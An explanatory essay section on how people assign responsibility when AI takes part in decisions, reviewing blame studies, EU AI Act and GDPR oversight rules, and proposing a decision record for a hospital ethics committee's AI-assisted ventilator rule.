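Participants gave the working AI some of the responsibility, even though they described it as a tool. After a crash, they still rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the AI's. When the driver avoided the crash, the two ratings were about equal, so the AI got more credit for success than blame for failure.

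Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a device only if it uses AI. The evidence is good for the device's rating but weaker for the driver's, which fell by 28 points with the AI device and by 17 with the ordinary one. The 17-point drop wasn't statistically significant in their main analysis, but that analysis had far fewer participants, and the difference between the two drops is modest.

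Another series of experiments seems at first to contradict these results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but nobody could tell which member had caused it. Across four studies with 296 to 602 participants each, people held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale and appeared even when participants imagined being the human member. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people considered the AI less autonomous, which made the human seem more in control.

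The two sets of results are compatible because they use different comparisons. A driver with a working AI seems less responsible than a driver without one, but a person who works with an AI seems more responsible than one who works with a human colleague. A committee member who tells the family "the system gave us the figures" may therefore get a little sympathy, but probably less than if a human statistician had supplied them. The four bank studies all concerned lending, and the researchers did not preregister them (publish their plans in advance).

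### When a human check protects the institution

In two studies published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, Yeun Joon Kim and four co-authors tested whether people blame a hospital less if a doctor reviews the AI's work. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, participants held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

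The researchers then compared three ways of working. In the first, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from a doctor. In the second, the AI produced a result and a doctor reviewed it or built on it. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's advice. Only the third approach significantly lowered the responsibility that participants assigned to the hospital, and it also made them less likely to complain.

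Many committees use the middle arrangement, with the AI writing a brief and the members reviewing it. If members write down their own views before comparing them with the brief, they come closer to the arrangement people found most acceptable.

The result also gives hospitals a dangerous incentive. Kim and his co-authors suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. This is good advice if the doctor has a real part in the decision. But a hospital that advertises human review while giving the doctor thirty seconds per patient protects its reputation by exposing her to the blame, as in Elish's cases.

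A system's design can have the same effect. Respondents in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) judged cases in which an AI agent issued a prescription. They usually assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals, except when the agent had referred the case to a clinician for review. When the clinician agreed with the agent, respondents held her less responsible if the agent had reported high confidence rather than low. Holding clinicians more responsible for referred cases is reasonable if the system refers only doubtful ones. But a developer could make the system refer nearly every case, leaving clinicians responsible for far more reviews than they could carry out.

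People who supervise AI also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They saw six possible actions each time, but the software let them choose from all six, or from only four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers made the drone crash in the last round whatever the participants did.

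Participants with a single option made better decisions in the earlier rounds but felt less responsible for the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt, and the number of options didn't affect how responsible they considered the developer. The hospital could therefore give its committee a shortlist of two rules without making the members feel less responsible than they would with a longer list. But the simulated software listed the right action in every round except the last. If someone leaves the best rule off a shortlist, members may still feel fully responsible for choosing a worse one.

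### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A jury can't order an AI system to pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the blame they would otherwise give to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

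In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave some of the blame to the AI. In the second, this blame moved to the victim or the user, rather than the company, in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

Such a shift could reduce the compensation the woman's family receives. Suppose the court values their loss at $100,000, and the jurors want to put 70 per cent of the fault on the hospital and 30 per cent on the AI. When they learn that they can't blame the AI, they put 90 per cent on the hospital and 10 per cent on the woman, because they now think she came to hospital too late. In states that reduce compensation by the victim's share of fault, the family gets $90,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the family gets nothing.

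Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow legal change that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover all the damages owed from any one of them. Explaining such legal rules to participants rarely changed how they divided fault, which suggests that juries would not distort their findings to get around the change. But the change would not help a victim whose own share of the blame had grown, because the court would already have reduced or refused the compensation.

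Fault inside an AI system is also hard to prove. *Explainability matters* (2025) points out that a patient who can't show a defect in the software may claim against the doctor instead because that is simpler. A revised European Union (EU) product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

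### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

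Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control. The requirement for separate verification is important for committees, because members who all read the same AI-written brief have not verified anything separately.

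None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, which include systems for triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but they are narrower when the decision uses health data.

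Having a doctor sign each decision may not be enough for a hospital to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an 8 per cent survival estimate could count as an automated decision if the bedside doctor always follows it. The committee's vote would not count as one, because it sets a general rule and does not concern one identifiable person.

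The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO have published broader principles, which are not binding on hospitals. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, WHO says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also suggests holding everyone who developed or deployed a system responsible for harm, without requiring proof of fault, so that no one can escape responsibility by blaming the others. In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO says that it must always be possible to attribute responsibility to people or existing legal entities, and that life-and-death decisions should generally not be left to AI.

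| Rule | Survival estimates for individual patients | AI-written brief on possible rules | Software that screens research applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably, once the duties apply | Probably not | Probably not |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if staff follow the estimates almost automatically | No | Only if it in effect rejects a researcher's application by itself |
| WHO guidance | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes for health research, but not binding |
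| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |

Much of an ethics committee's work therefore falls outside the binding rules on human oversight. American law has no general equivalent of Article 14, though some states regulate particular uses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law on important decisions that automated systems have materially influenced. In discrimination cases, it holds developers and deployers each responsible for their share of the fault. A judge or jury cannot determine those shares fairly without knowing what each party knew at the time.

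### A model record

The hospital can supply this information only if somebody wrote it down before the harm occurred. People who know that a patient died tend to think the danger was obvious, and members may honestly misremember their earlier doubts. The record below would take a few pages for the ventilator rule.

| Entry | What to write down | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording of the vote and the alternatives | What did the committee decide, and what else could it have chosen? |
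| AI version | The system's name, version and settings, and the patients the developer tested it on | Did other decisions rely on the same faulty version? |
| Inputs | The data, documents and instructions that people gave the system | Did the error start with the software or with what it received? |
| Advice shown | An unedited copy of the output, with the date each member received it | What could the members have known? |
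| Checks | Who checked which claims, how, and what nobody checked | Did the committee take reasonable care? |
| Reasons and votes | Each member's first view, final vote and reasons, under their name | Who can explain the rule, and who objected to it? |
| Departures from the advice | What the committee rejected or changed, and why | Did the members judge the advice, and did a change cause the harm? |
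| Review | A named reviewer, a date, and the results that would trigger an earlier review | Who should have noticed the problem, and when? |

The record needs a copy of the AI system's output because the same system may give a different answer a month later. It should note where members departed from the advice, and also where they followed it despite doubts. If a doctor wrote, "I accepted the estimates, although our lung patients seem to do better," a reviewer would know to check the estimates for lung patients first.

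Some of these entries could prevent harm as well as explain it. In filling in which patients the developer had tested, the chair would have noticed that this information was missing from the brief. Under "Checks", she would have had to write that nobody had compared the estimates with the hospital's records for each disease. She would have found it hard to call a vote after writing that.

The committee's record doesn't show what happened to any particular patient. The bedside doctor should therefore note the estimate she saw, whether she had reason to doubt it, and whether she asked a senior colleague to make an exception. One administrator told Nouis and colleagues that the trust logged every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, so that it could investigate both the software and its users when errors recurred. But clinicians there worried that the trust's process for investigating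 serious incidents didn't include the AI logs. The hospital should give its investigators access to both records from the start.

Members may object that a detailed record will help people sue them. They might then write cautiously and leave out their real doubts. The hospital can reduce this risk by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest doubt and by limiting who sees the names, but it can't promise that a court will never ask for the record. A careful member still has some reason to want a detailed record, because without it she may be unable to show that she asked the right question and got a wrong answer.

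The reviewer should be someone who neither drafted nor voted on the rule. For the ventilator rule, the hospital could schedule reviews four weeks after the season starts and again in the spring, and hold one immediately if a doctor reports that the estimates look wrong for any group of patients. If the review confirms the error about lung disease, the hospital should suspend the 10 per cent minimum for those patients the same day, tell the developer and any other hospitals known to use the same version, and look for earlier patients whom the rule wrongly excluded. The chair and one member who voted for the rule should then meet the woman's family, bring the record, and tell them which check nobody made.
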